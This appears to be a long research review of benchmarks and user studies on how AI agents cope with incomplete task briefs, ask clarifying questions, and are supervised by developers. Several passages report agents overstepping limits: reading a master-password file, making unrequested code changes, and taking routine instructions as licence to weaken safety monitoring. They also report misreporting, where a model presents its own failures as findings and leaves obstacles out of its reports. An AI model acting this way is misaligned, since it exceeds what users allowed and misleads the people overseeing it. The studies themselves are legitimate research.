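Wider access therefore solves some of these problems completely, helps a little with the letter D and doesn't help with the clerk's indecision. Privacy rules may also restrict access. For example, Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which a company may not allow for data about its customers' debts.

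Choudhuri and colleagues argue that a developer's tacit knowledge reaches an AI only once somebody makes it explicit, such as in a specification, a test or a standing instruction. The offshore studies found something similar about suppliers. Their claim about AI is an interpretation of the survey, not a measurement, and it may be slightly too strong, since an agent could infer some habits from old records, as an observant engineer could. But when the records can be read in two ways, the agent needs a person to choose between them.

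### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing agents as suppliers, because it gives them freelance jobs that people have already done. Its 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, include animations, architectural plans, product designs, web games and data dashboards. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, whereas an agent's attempt cost $2.34 on average.

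For each project, the freelancer who did the job supplied the written brief, the input files and the finished work, and the researchers went back to freelancers when something was missing. They kept a project only if the brief and files were complete enough to do the work without further information. They also left out back-end programming, which would have included most of the late-customers report, and work that requires talking to the client. The instructions to agents included "Do not ask any questions."

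Three evaluators then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

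This rise reduces the time a client must spend checking to find a good result. At 2.5%, a client with many such projects would have had to check 40 results to find one good one, which would take 7.6 hours at the evaluators' pace. At 41.3%, the client would have to check between two and three, which would take about 28 minutes. The true time is probably longer than 28 minutes, because Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as the obvious errors disappear. In 2025 many errors were very obvious, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

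If the briefs stayed the same, the rise means that on at least 39 of every 100 projects, the best agent of 2025 failed and a later one succeeded with no more information. The earlier agent failed on those projects because it lacked ability, not because the brief left out what the client wanted. Mistakes in delegated work are therefore not always the fault of the instructions.

The index can't separate poor work from lost intent in the projects that agents still fail. The researchers sorted the 2025 failures into corrupted files, incomplete work, poor quality and inconsistencies, with no category for work that misread the brief. More importantly, they had removed most opportunities for requirements loss before the agents started. A freelancer who has finished a job knows what the client turned out to want, and can put it in the brief. The researchers also sometimes told evaluators to ignore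 features of the human work that the brief didn't mention. Evaluators playing a reasonable client can't know about a private habit like the letter D, so they could pass a report that included the eleven disputed customers.

A score of 41.3% therefore comes closer to measuring how well an agent works after someone has successfully explained the job. To measure lost intent, researchers could give some agents the client's first message and others the cleaned brief, then ask the client to accept or reject each result without knowing which version the agent had received. The gap between the two acceptance rates would show how much the cleaning had contributed.

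## Whether agents notice missing requirements and ask

The Remote Labor Index gave agents complete briefs and told them not to ask questions. In several newer tests, the request is incomplete and the agent may ask clarification questions. These are questions that the recipient of a task asks to fill a gap or settle an ambiguity in the instructions.

Researchers usually build these tests by removing some requirements from a complete task description. They give the agent what is left and check its work against the full version. A second AI model plays the client and answers the agent's questions from the full version. Some tests allow questions only before the work starts, and others allow them throughout.

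In such a test, the agent might receive only "a report of late customers", while the simulated client would have a page with the due date, the $50 limit and the meaning of the letter D. The client would explain the D's only if the agent asked whether to leave anyone out. Without that explanation, the agent would include the eleven disputed customers and fail.

### Freelance jobs with a simulated client

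*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the test most like an offshore project. Its 100 tasks come from real software jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. Several of the researchers work for Upwork. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to pick out 512 requirements that mattered to the finished software from the clients' original requests and their conversations with freelancers. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked the tasks.

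The agent starts with the incomplete request and a folder of files. It can inspect the files and ask the client any number of questions, but it can't start building until it ends the conversation, and after that it gets no more help. The researchers then start two runs, each with everything the agent has learned. In one, the agent builds the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wanted. The runs are separate so that these questions can't give the builder hints.

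| Model | Tasks passed | Score on questions about the requirements | Agent's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
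| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

With 100 tasks, the order of the top few models could be due to chance. The results also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

To measure how much the questions helped, the researchers ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions.

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
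| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking therefore recovered 62% of the difference between an incomplete and a complete request for Luna, and 52% for Flash. The first column probably makes not asking look worse than it is, because the acceptance tests run the software with particular commands and expect particular output formats, which an agent that can't ask has to guess. A person might have found some of the failed programs usable. Li and colleagues didn't run the strongest models this way, so the size of the gap for GPT-6 Astra is unknown.

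The agents could ask as many questions as they wanted, but when they stopped, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. This was partly because the client's rules had it answer only what the agent asked, and tell an agent that asked for the whole specification to choose a topic first. The agents worked out some of the remaining requirements from the files.

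### Requirements that agents understood but did not build

GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of individual requirements but completed only 67% of tasks, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. In the question-answering run, Astra had correctly explained about two thirds of the requirements it missed, and Luna about a third of its own. So for Astra, the strongest model, more explanation from the client would probably fix only some of the failures.

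In one task, Luna correctly explained that badly formed data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But the program it wrote converted badly formed data into an empty history and reported no error. The $50 limit got lost in a similar way, after the team lead had understood it. The comparison isn't exact, because Luna answered the questions and built the software in separate runs, and it may have understood less when building.

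*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in 480 tasks based on open-source projects. The agents started from a vague request of about 276 tokens, while the full description averaged 6,764, and they could ask up to 16 questions as they worked. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases, 38.2%. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude did (73.7% against 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer cases.

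Peng and colleagues then varied how many questions one model, GLM-5.1, could ask on 50 smaller tasks. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 increased the pass rate from 22.9% to 37.4%. Raising it again to 24 uncovered more requirements, but the pass rate fell to 34.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Examples that the agent could run helped much more. When the researchers put files of sample inputs and expected outputs in GLM-5.1's workspace, its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. It could have obtained the same examples by asking, and it uncovered slightly fewer requirements than it did without the files. This supports the case for including acceptance tests in the specification. However, some of the gain may have come from the files also showing the exact format in which the final tests would run the program.

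Four of the six models did worse with the vague request and a list of every answer the client could have given than with the full specification. Gilb's advice to write each answer into the specification may therefore help agents too.

### Missing goals and unstated limits

An agent can only ask about a gap it notices, and some gaps are easier to notice than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder. One version is complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do or read) are either missing or ambiguous.

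The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. They paired each model with four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work, and ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in all.

| Version of the task | Finished the work | Respected the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
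| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what answers would have achieved. If an agent asked something, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. In simplified form, the estimated gain is

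$$\text{gain} = c\,(F - J),$$

where $c$ is the share of runs in which the agent asked, $F$ is the success rate expected for those runs with complete information, and $J$ is the success rate they actually had.

Averaged over the missing and ambiguous versions, the estimated gain is 15.3 percentage points for goals and about 3 for constraints. Respect for constraints rises by 4.5 points, to 30%. The gain for missing constraints is small mainly because agents rarely asked about them, so the estimate doesn't show that asking does little to prevent violations. For missing goals, $c$ is 0.318 and $F-J$ is about 0.755, which gives 24 points. For missing constraints, $F-J$ is nearly as high, at 0.648, but $c$ is 0.049, so the gain is 3.2 points. If agents had asked about missing constraints as often as they asked about missing goals, and the value of each question had stayed at 0.648, the gain would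 have been about 21 points.

The estimate also assumes that one question gets the agent all the missing information, even if the question covered only part of it. The 15 points for goals are therefore probably too high for the questions that agents did ask.

Agents probably ask about missing goals more than missing constraints because they can't finish without a goal. In the folder task, GLM-5.3 inspected the existing policy and then wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action." Agents can still finish when constraints are missing, and they did so slightly more often than when the constraints were included. Similarly, a developer can finish the late-customers report without hearing about disputed invoices.

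Invisibility can explain only part of this. In the ambiguous version, the request mentioned constraints the agent could have asked about, but it asked in only 5.8% of runs. Agents seem to ask when they are stuck, and much less often when they could carry on and do something the client would object to. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

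The 4.7% doesn't measure how often agents respect unwritten rules in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that could read protected material and counted reading it as a violation even when the request hadn't forbidden it. Unlike the meaning of the letter D, some of these rules could have been guessed by a sensible person. In one task, the agent only had to create a storage area, but without the stated rule it read a file of master passwords in all three runs.

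The harness affected how often agents asked. With the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. A company may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more questions by changing only the harness. But the simplest remedy is for the client to state the constraints first, as Huang and colleagues recommend.

### Gaps and vague words

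In AM-Bench, missing information did more damage than ambiguous information every time. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) found the opposite in *ClarEval*, using GPT-4o, a much older model, on short programming problems. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when the description was clear, 10.4% when technical details were missing, 9.8% when the goal was missing and 6.7% when a vague term replaced a precise one. If the test used all 164 problems in the standard set, as these percentages suggest, GPT-4o solved only five or six fewer problems with vague terms than with missing information. AM-Bench is better evidence about whether missing or ambiguous information does more damage.

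Vague words may still be riskier than missing ones. Agents in AM-Bench asked questions in 32% of runs when the goal was missing but in only 13% when it was ambiguous. Without answers, they succeeded less often with missing goals than with ambiguous ones. Once the researchers credited the questions with full answers, the order reversed, with an estimated success rate of 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous ones. An agent is more likely to notice a gap than an ambiguity, and would probably interpret the clerk's word "late" one way without asking.

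### Which questions are worth asking

Every question takes some of the client's time, and many answers make no difference to the work. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, use the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller, but it wouldn't help the agent choose. Asking when the traveller has to arrive would. The researchers define the value of a question as

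$$g = Q - V,$$

where $Q$ is the result the agent can expect if it asks and $V$ is the result it can expect if it carries on without that question. They estimate both by running the task several times from the same point, with and without the question, and train the agent on the difference.

With Qwen3-4B, a small model, this raised success at travel planning to 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative method. The gains elsewhere were smaller, and some could be due to chance. The researchers also tried steering the training toward questions that reveal the most about the user. In two of six settings, this did slightly worse than no steering, which fits their view that informative questions aren't always useful.

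How much a question helps also depends on how well the agent guesses. On one set of incomplete requests, the trained agent gave a correct final answer 48% of the time but settled every missing point only 35% of the time. A client who looks only at the finished work can't tell a lucky guess from a requirement the agent checked.

*CONTRA* (2026) takes a similar approach to code, looking for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. Its test also includes tasks with no missing requirements and counts questions about them as mistakes, because an agent that always asks isn't noticing whether anything is missing.

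Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help an agent fix software bugs. They removed information from real bug reports and let a model ask questions before a separate agent, Seed OSS 36B, tried to fix the bug. They also trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for the most useful information and avoid asking for things the user couldn't know.

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
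|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three bugs in a test of 250 bug reports. More importantly, it did about as well while asking 41% fewer questions. It asked much more often about the error itself, the information the researchers had found most strongly linked with success, although their ranking of information types was statistically uncertain.

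The paper also argues that people often leave out information that matters little and include information that matters more. This claim is unreliable because the paper's figures conflict. In a table, error details are missing from 65% of incomplete reports, but the figure in the text is 33%.

The advice about wording is more useful. Users could more often answer questions about things they could see, such as an error message or a version number, than questions about how the program worked inside. For the rental company, "Can you send me yesterday's call list?" is a better question than "How should I filter the invoice table?" But only about 37% of CLARITI's and GPT-5's questions asked for something the complete bug report contained.

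Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions make the agent perform worse by cluttering its instructions. When they left out the training that discourages such questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely higher than with no questions at all. But the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37% to 34%, too small a change to explain most of the drop.

### Asking early and asking together

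In SWE-Clar, agents did worse when Li and colleagues let them alternate between asking and coding than when they had to ask everything first. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also scored lower on the questions about what the client wanted. The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. Another possibility is that an agent that can ask later starts coding before it has asked enough. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of agent research, describes a similar result from a test called IDRBench, in which questions at the planning stage brought the most benefit for the effort they required.

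Showing the client early versions may still be useful. The requirements in SWE-Clar were fixed, so the client could not discover a new one by reacting to a design, as the product manager did in Fricker and Glinz's study. The result also comes from two of the weaker models, but it suggests that an agent should ask its obvious questions before it writes code.

Agents also differ in how they group their questions. In ClarEval, GPT-5-Coder tended to ask about several gaps in one message. It recovered 95% of the missing technical details, in an average of 1.5 rounds each. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about one detail, waited for the answer, and only then noticed the next gap. It recovered 64%, in an average of 2.4 rounds. Both models are old, but the difference still matters when the client is a person, who may not answer at once as a simulated client does. The second Irish project in Vidolov and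 Kelly's study lost a day with every email.

### Clients who always know the answer

Nearly all these results depend on a simulated client behaving like a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models playing the user with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. The models tested as judges also often rated the agent higher than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found simulated users more polite than people. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants did substantially worse with simulated users trained on real people's messages.

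Simulated users may also react less to disagreement. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), the main simulated user reacted far less than real people did when the assistant challenged its opinion. It tended to repeat its request, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Three other models behaved more like real people. A weak reaction matters if an agent tells the clerk that her two uses of "late" conflict, since a real clerk might defend her wording before she saw the problem.

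Researchers are trying to make simulated users more varied. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tests agents with three types, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds its users from recorded sessions with coding agents.

These scores may understate how much agents would learn from a more talkative client, because SWE-Clar's client may not volunteer new requirements. A real manager who is asked about the 30 days might add that the finance director has just changed the figure to 45.

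The larger problem is that the simulated client has a complete list of requirements from the start. Where a real client had changed their mind, Li and colleagues used the final version. In the original Upwork conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation. Some of those clients may have known what they wanted but not mentioned it. Others may not have decided yet, so asking them on the first day would not have produced the right answer.

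Even with the complete list, the simulated client made mistakes. A second model reviewed every reply before the agent saw it and sent back 561 of 4,418. Just over half of the replies it sent back were wrong, so at least 7% of all first replies were wrong. A real client usually has neither the list nor the reviewer. If the agent asked the clerk what she meant by "late", she would probably give a quick answer that worked for most customers but was wrong for the one who had paid half his invoice, and the agent would build the wrong report even though it had asked a good question.

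## What people tell agents and what checking costs them

Unlike the simulated clients in these tests, real users have to work out what to write and then check what the agent returns. Since 2025, researchers have observed, interviewed and surveyed people doing this. Their studies describe the work in some detail but rarely measure how long it takes.

### Writing for a colleague and writing for an AI

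In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe one project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. Seven were software engineers, six were researchers and three designed user interfaces. All had a lot of experience with long-running AI tools and came from the research team's own institution. Each chose a project that would occupy a new team member for several months, such as building a note-taking tool or planning a home renovation, and had 20 minutes to write each version.

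The versions for the AI averaged 346 words and those for a colleague 175. Both usually covered why the project mattered, what success would look like and which questions were still open. But people gave the colleague a goal and left open how to reach it, while they gave the AI more prescriptive instructions. The researchers compare the first approach to a compass and the second to railway tracks. All 16 people prescribed the AI's outputs, eight named the sources to use, and about half said when it had to stop and check in. The participant planning a renovation listed the city departments whose rules the AI should read. He would have left that list out for a human expert, because he wouldn't hire one who didn't know to go to the planning department.

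If the accounts manager wrote this way, she might ask a colleague to work out who the office should phone each morning about late payments. She would give the AI the columns, the file to read, the date to count from and an instruction to show her ten names before continuing.

Participants gave the AI more detail because they expected it to be a "literal executor" that would follow the wording of an instruction but miss its intent. One feared that an AI told to use a database would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would guess that the project needed a simple one. Participants also expected the AI to continue despite any uncertainty until it had produced something, so they added mandatory pauses to their instructions.

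The study compares instructions written for an AI with instructions written for a colleague, but an offshore client writes to a stranger. Participants trusted the colleague partly because somebody had already vetted and hired that person. Clients also write rigid, detailed instructions for human strangers, as defenders of fuller specifications advise. If participants had also written a version for an outside contractor, the study would have shown how many of the extra 171 words were due to the reader being an AI and how many to the reader being new. Nobody carried out the instructions, so the study doesn't show whether the longer versions would have led to better work.

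Participants wanted an AI that would question an unclear goal as a colleague might, but without needing the tact and encouragement that a colleague needs from them. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the AI should first show a rough draft, much like an implementation proposal, and then do a small version of the whole job. A trial run on ten invoices might show that the agent can't open the payments file. The researchers haven't built or tested any of this.

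### Whether agents still take instructions literally

The latest models at the time of the study were Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a much newer model, describes Astra as markedly better at understanding what users intend and at restraining its own actions. OpenAI is selling the model, but the SWE-Clar test gives its description some support, because Astra understood most of what the client wanted even though the client had fully explained only some of it.

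"Literal" was never quite the right word, though, because agents also make changes nobody asked for. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched developers use a coding agent in early 2025. When a prompt did not ask for any code changes, the agent made some anyway 38% of the time. Developers still had this complaint with later models. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested.

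So newer models give people less reason to believe that an AI can't infer what they mean. It still seems reasonable to fear that an AI will carry on when it should stop, since agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about missing constraints. If so, people can probably cut many step-by-step instructions but should keep the limits and stopping points. Giving a current model both versions of each participant's document would be an easy way to check.

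### Handing over a whole issue or working step by step

The 19 developers in Kumar and colleagues' study all worked at Microsoft. They tried to resolve 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in projects they had already contributed to. They used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most had never used such an agent, and most sessions lasted about an hour. An issue counted as resolved if the developer was satisfied with the change, even if some setup or testing remained. The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons and resolved 16 of the other 29.

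Some developers gave the agent the entire issue description and asked it to solve the problem. They succeeded 38% of the time. Others divided the issue into steps and approved each one before asking for the next, and they succeeded 83% of the time. This took more effort. They wrote an average of 11 prompts per issue instead of 7 and read more of the existing code themselves.

The gap is large, but it is based on few issues, and the counts are somewhat unclear. If every success belongs to one of the two groups, the percentages must stand for 6 of 16 issues and 10 of 12, but elsewhere the paper attributes 18 issues to the developers who worked in steps. The developers also chose their own approach. One said they trusted the agent with self-contained issues and guided it through the wider ones, which would make working in steps look worse than it is. But a developer who can divide an issue into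 steps already understands much of the solution, which would make working in steps look better than it is.

The researchers also recorded what people told the agent. Some of it came from the issue description or a test log. The rest was the developers' own knowledge, such as "Usually we don't set an upperbound", a habit of one project like the accounts office's letter D. Developers succeeded in 14 of the 22 issues where they supplied such knowledge, and in 2 of the 7 where they didn't. Longer attempts may explain part of the difference, because they give people more chances both to share knowledge and to succeed.

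Developers included this kind of knowledge in 49% of prompts that asked for new code and in 65% of prompts that asked the agent to correct its code. Among the 12 developers with managerial roles, the figures were 45% and 75%. People often mentioned a local habit only after the agent had gone against it. Similarly, the clerk would probably mention disputes only after seeing a disputed customer on her list. The offshore studies of two-way exchange found something similar with human suppliers.

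Developers also wrote some of the code by hand in most of the issues they resolved with the agent. They resolved 11 of the 14 issues in which they wrote some code themselves, but only 5 of the 15 in which they wrote none. Similarly, the German bank's own staff took over much of the supplier's share of the work on the FRONTEND project.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 38% is very weak evidence of what happens when someone hands a whole issue to an agent today. The finding about when people mention what they know should last longer, because it describes the people's behavior rather than the model's.

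### Work that developers keep

Wu and colleagues asked developers why they sometimes worked without an agent, and respondents could give several reasons. The most common, given by 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. Just over half (51%) wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% said that further guidance and correction would take more effort than the task itself. These are shares of developers, so they don't show how many tasks people did without an agent.

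The effort argument fits the earlier notation for retries, with $W$ for writing the instructions, $n$ for the number of attempts and $c$ for checking each one. If doing the task by hand costs $d$ and the agent itself is almost free, a person should keep the task when

$$d < W + nc.$$

A better agent reduces $n$, but never below one. Suppose a developer can correct a column heading in two minutes, but needs one minute to write the request and two to check the change. Delegating would then take a minute longer even with a perfect agent, unless the developer stopped checking. So some small tasks should stay with people however capable agents become.

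Nobody knows $n$ beforehand. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, most of them at one large technology company. The developers couldn't always tell in advance how much guidance an agent would need, or when the effort of guiding it would outweigh the benefit. The word "further" in Wu and colleagues' question also suggests that some people give up partway. By then they have briefed the agent and checked its work at least once, and they still have the task to do.

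Wanting to understand the problem is a different kind of reason for working without an agent, because the benefit comes later. A developer who never touches part of a program gradually loses the ability to brief an agent about it or judge the result. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) quote a developer who regularly rewrites a risky piece of code without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

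### From writing code to briefing and review

Park and colleagues watched 19 developers work with agents for about 40 minutes each, on tasks from their own projects, and then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The researchers compared the drawings with an older account of supervising machines such as autopilots, in which the supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands. With an agent, the plan is already in ordinary language, so writing it and giving the instruction are one step.

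This makes the plan more important, and people put a lot into it. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Developers described listing what the agent must not touch, defining "done" in one line, and having the agent question them until nothing was unclear. Some said the agent could finish in a single pass if the plan was good enough. The researchers picked the threads with the most talk about supervision, so these developers are probably unusually careful users.

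It is hard to know how much detail a plan needs. One interviewee gave Dhanorkar and colleagues the example of a journey with a break. An agent might build that particular break into the program when the developer wanted a setting for the length of a break. Even a good plan leaves gaps. One developer told Park and colleagues that the agent fills them by guessing, and that the guesses become visible only at review.

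The studies disagree about how closely people watch an agent while it works. Kumar and colleagues' developers followed it live for 84% of their prompts, but most of them were new to the tool and a researcher was observing them. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely watched. They used agents every week and divided their tasks into pieces small enough to check afterwards, so they may have moved the effort from watching to planning. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 57% said they watched and stepped in when needed.

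Checking afterwards is also hard. Interviewees found the agent's code slower to read than their own, and one spent quite some time trying to understand it just to change something like a font size. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have altered something else. If a full review takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), three rounds take an hour, even if each correction changes a single line. Sending all the objections together would therefore help.

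To save time, many interviewees treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. Both shortcuts could hide a lost requirement. For example, the plan for the late-customers report might include the $50 limit, which would reassure the manager even if the program didn't apply it.

People can also check an agent's code but overlook its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running a risky command or reading a sensitive file. A manager could read every line of the late-customers program and still let the agent email the customers.

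Asking the agent for evidence may make checking easier. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) ran Claude models 64 times on ten small tasks. Some runs started from an ordinary request, and others from a document that also listed the permitted files, the expected tests and the evidence to return. Every run passed the hidden tests, so the document did not improve the software. But with the document, 80% of reports stated known limitations, up from 0%, and 93% listed the changed files with reasons, up from 7%.

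Reviewers also rated the evidence higher, at 4.7 out of 5 compared with 3.9. But these reviewers were AI models, and Schmalbach did not measure review time. The reports were also twice as long, so a person might have spent longer on them. Still, asking for known limitations takes only one sentence, and it addresses the problem of agents leaving out obstacles.

### Reported effort and measured time

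In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The answers don't show how long any of the work took, but both can be true because an hour of reading unfamiliar code may be more tiring than two hours of writing your own.

People are poor judges of how much time AI tools save them. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Becker, Rush and colleagues, in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, though they had taken 19% longer. They also cite Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), who found that programmers using GitHub Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Both studies used much older tools, and today's agents may well save time. But there is no reason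 to think that people have become better at estimating how long their own work takes.

The observational studies could have supplied better figures. Kumar and colleagues recorded every session but did not analyse how long each activity took, because they had asked the developers to think aloud. Park and colleagues counted passages instead, marking 366 about review, 204 about planning and 40 about fixing code by hand in the first 30 threads they coded. These counts measure how much developers discuss each activity, not how long they spend on it, and developers may discuss review a lot because it annoys them.

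### Epoch AI's test on its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested agents on work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a list of points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In October 2026 the highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

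A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, so the scores understate how much of its work agents can do. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

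The difference between the two models helps to separate lost intent from lack of ability. If both had the same brief and the averages weigh the same points, Fable met at least 17% of the points that Astra missed, since

$$82\% - 65\% = 17\%.$$

So a model with the same information could have made up about half of Astra's 35-point shortfall. At most 18 points could have depended on something Epoch knew that wasn't in the brief, and some of those were probably beyond Fable's ability as well.

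The examples from October support the same conclusion. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A researcher should know to avoid this without being told. The carmaker's Indian engineers lacked the same sort of occupational knowledge when they gave a truck two filler pipes.

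A failed chart is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. House style is client-specific knowledge, and Epoch had supplied it only as examples. The carmaker's engineers had found that examples worked best with arrows pointing to what mattered. Epoch could add a sentence such as "make one comparison per chart" and rerun the task. The new chart would show whether the model had lacked the rule or the skill, since only a lack of skill would leave it cluttered.

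Hong's report also describes models that reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Most of this sounds like a lack of ability, although which findings are key depends partly on Epoch's readers. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for anyone hoping to save time by letting an agent review itself. Some of the developers on Reddit used a model from another company as the reviewer, which should help if each model's bias favours its own work.

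### How these costs compare with an offshore client's

The four kinds of extra cost that Dibbern and colleagues found at the German bank all have counterparts here.

| Offshore client's extra cost | The same work with an agent | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Writing and revising the plan | Length of the instructions (Petridis and colleagues) |
| Knowledge transfer | Telling the agent about local habits | Share of prompts that did so (Kumar and colleagues) |
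| Control | Watching, reviewing and correcting | How often people checked (Kumar and colleagues) and how demanding they found it (Wu and colleagues) |
| Coordination | Dividing the work and running several agents | Descriptions of how people did it (Park and colleagues) |

These studies can be used to compare the kinds of work but not the amounts. Kumar and colleagues' study is the closest to the German one because it covers both the extra work people did and whether the project succeeded. But the developers in it understood both the requirements and the code. The accounts manager can't read a program, so she couldn't have written the missing part herself or checked the changes line by line, and would have to judge the list of names instead.

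The offshore research doesn't offer many figures to compare with either, since the German bank never tracked its extra hours. The carmaker's task logs are the exception. If $H$ is the time a person spends on all four kinds of extra work and $D$ is the time the task itself would take a person, the burden of delegating is

$$E = \frac{H}{D}.$$

Based on the communication and rework in the logs, $E$ was about 13% across both countries, excluding the coordinators' time. At that rate, someone who gives an agent a two-hour task could spend about 16 minutes briefing it, checking its work and correcting it.

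No study here gives a comparable figure for agents. Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index needed less than 2% of the time a freelancer had spent on the median project, but they had the freelancer's version for comparison and did not have to write the brief or correct anything.

To get a fair figure, researchers could randomly assign similar tasks to people working by hand and people using an agent, and log the minutes spent on each kind of extra work. They should include clients who can't program, because these most resemble offshore clients. They would also have to follow the software after the client accepts it, which none of the studies of developers did. Their counts would have left out the eleven phone calls to customers with disputed invoices and the time the office spent apologising.
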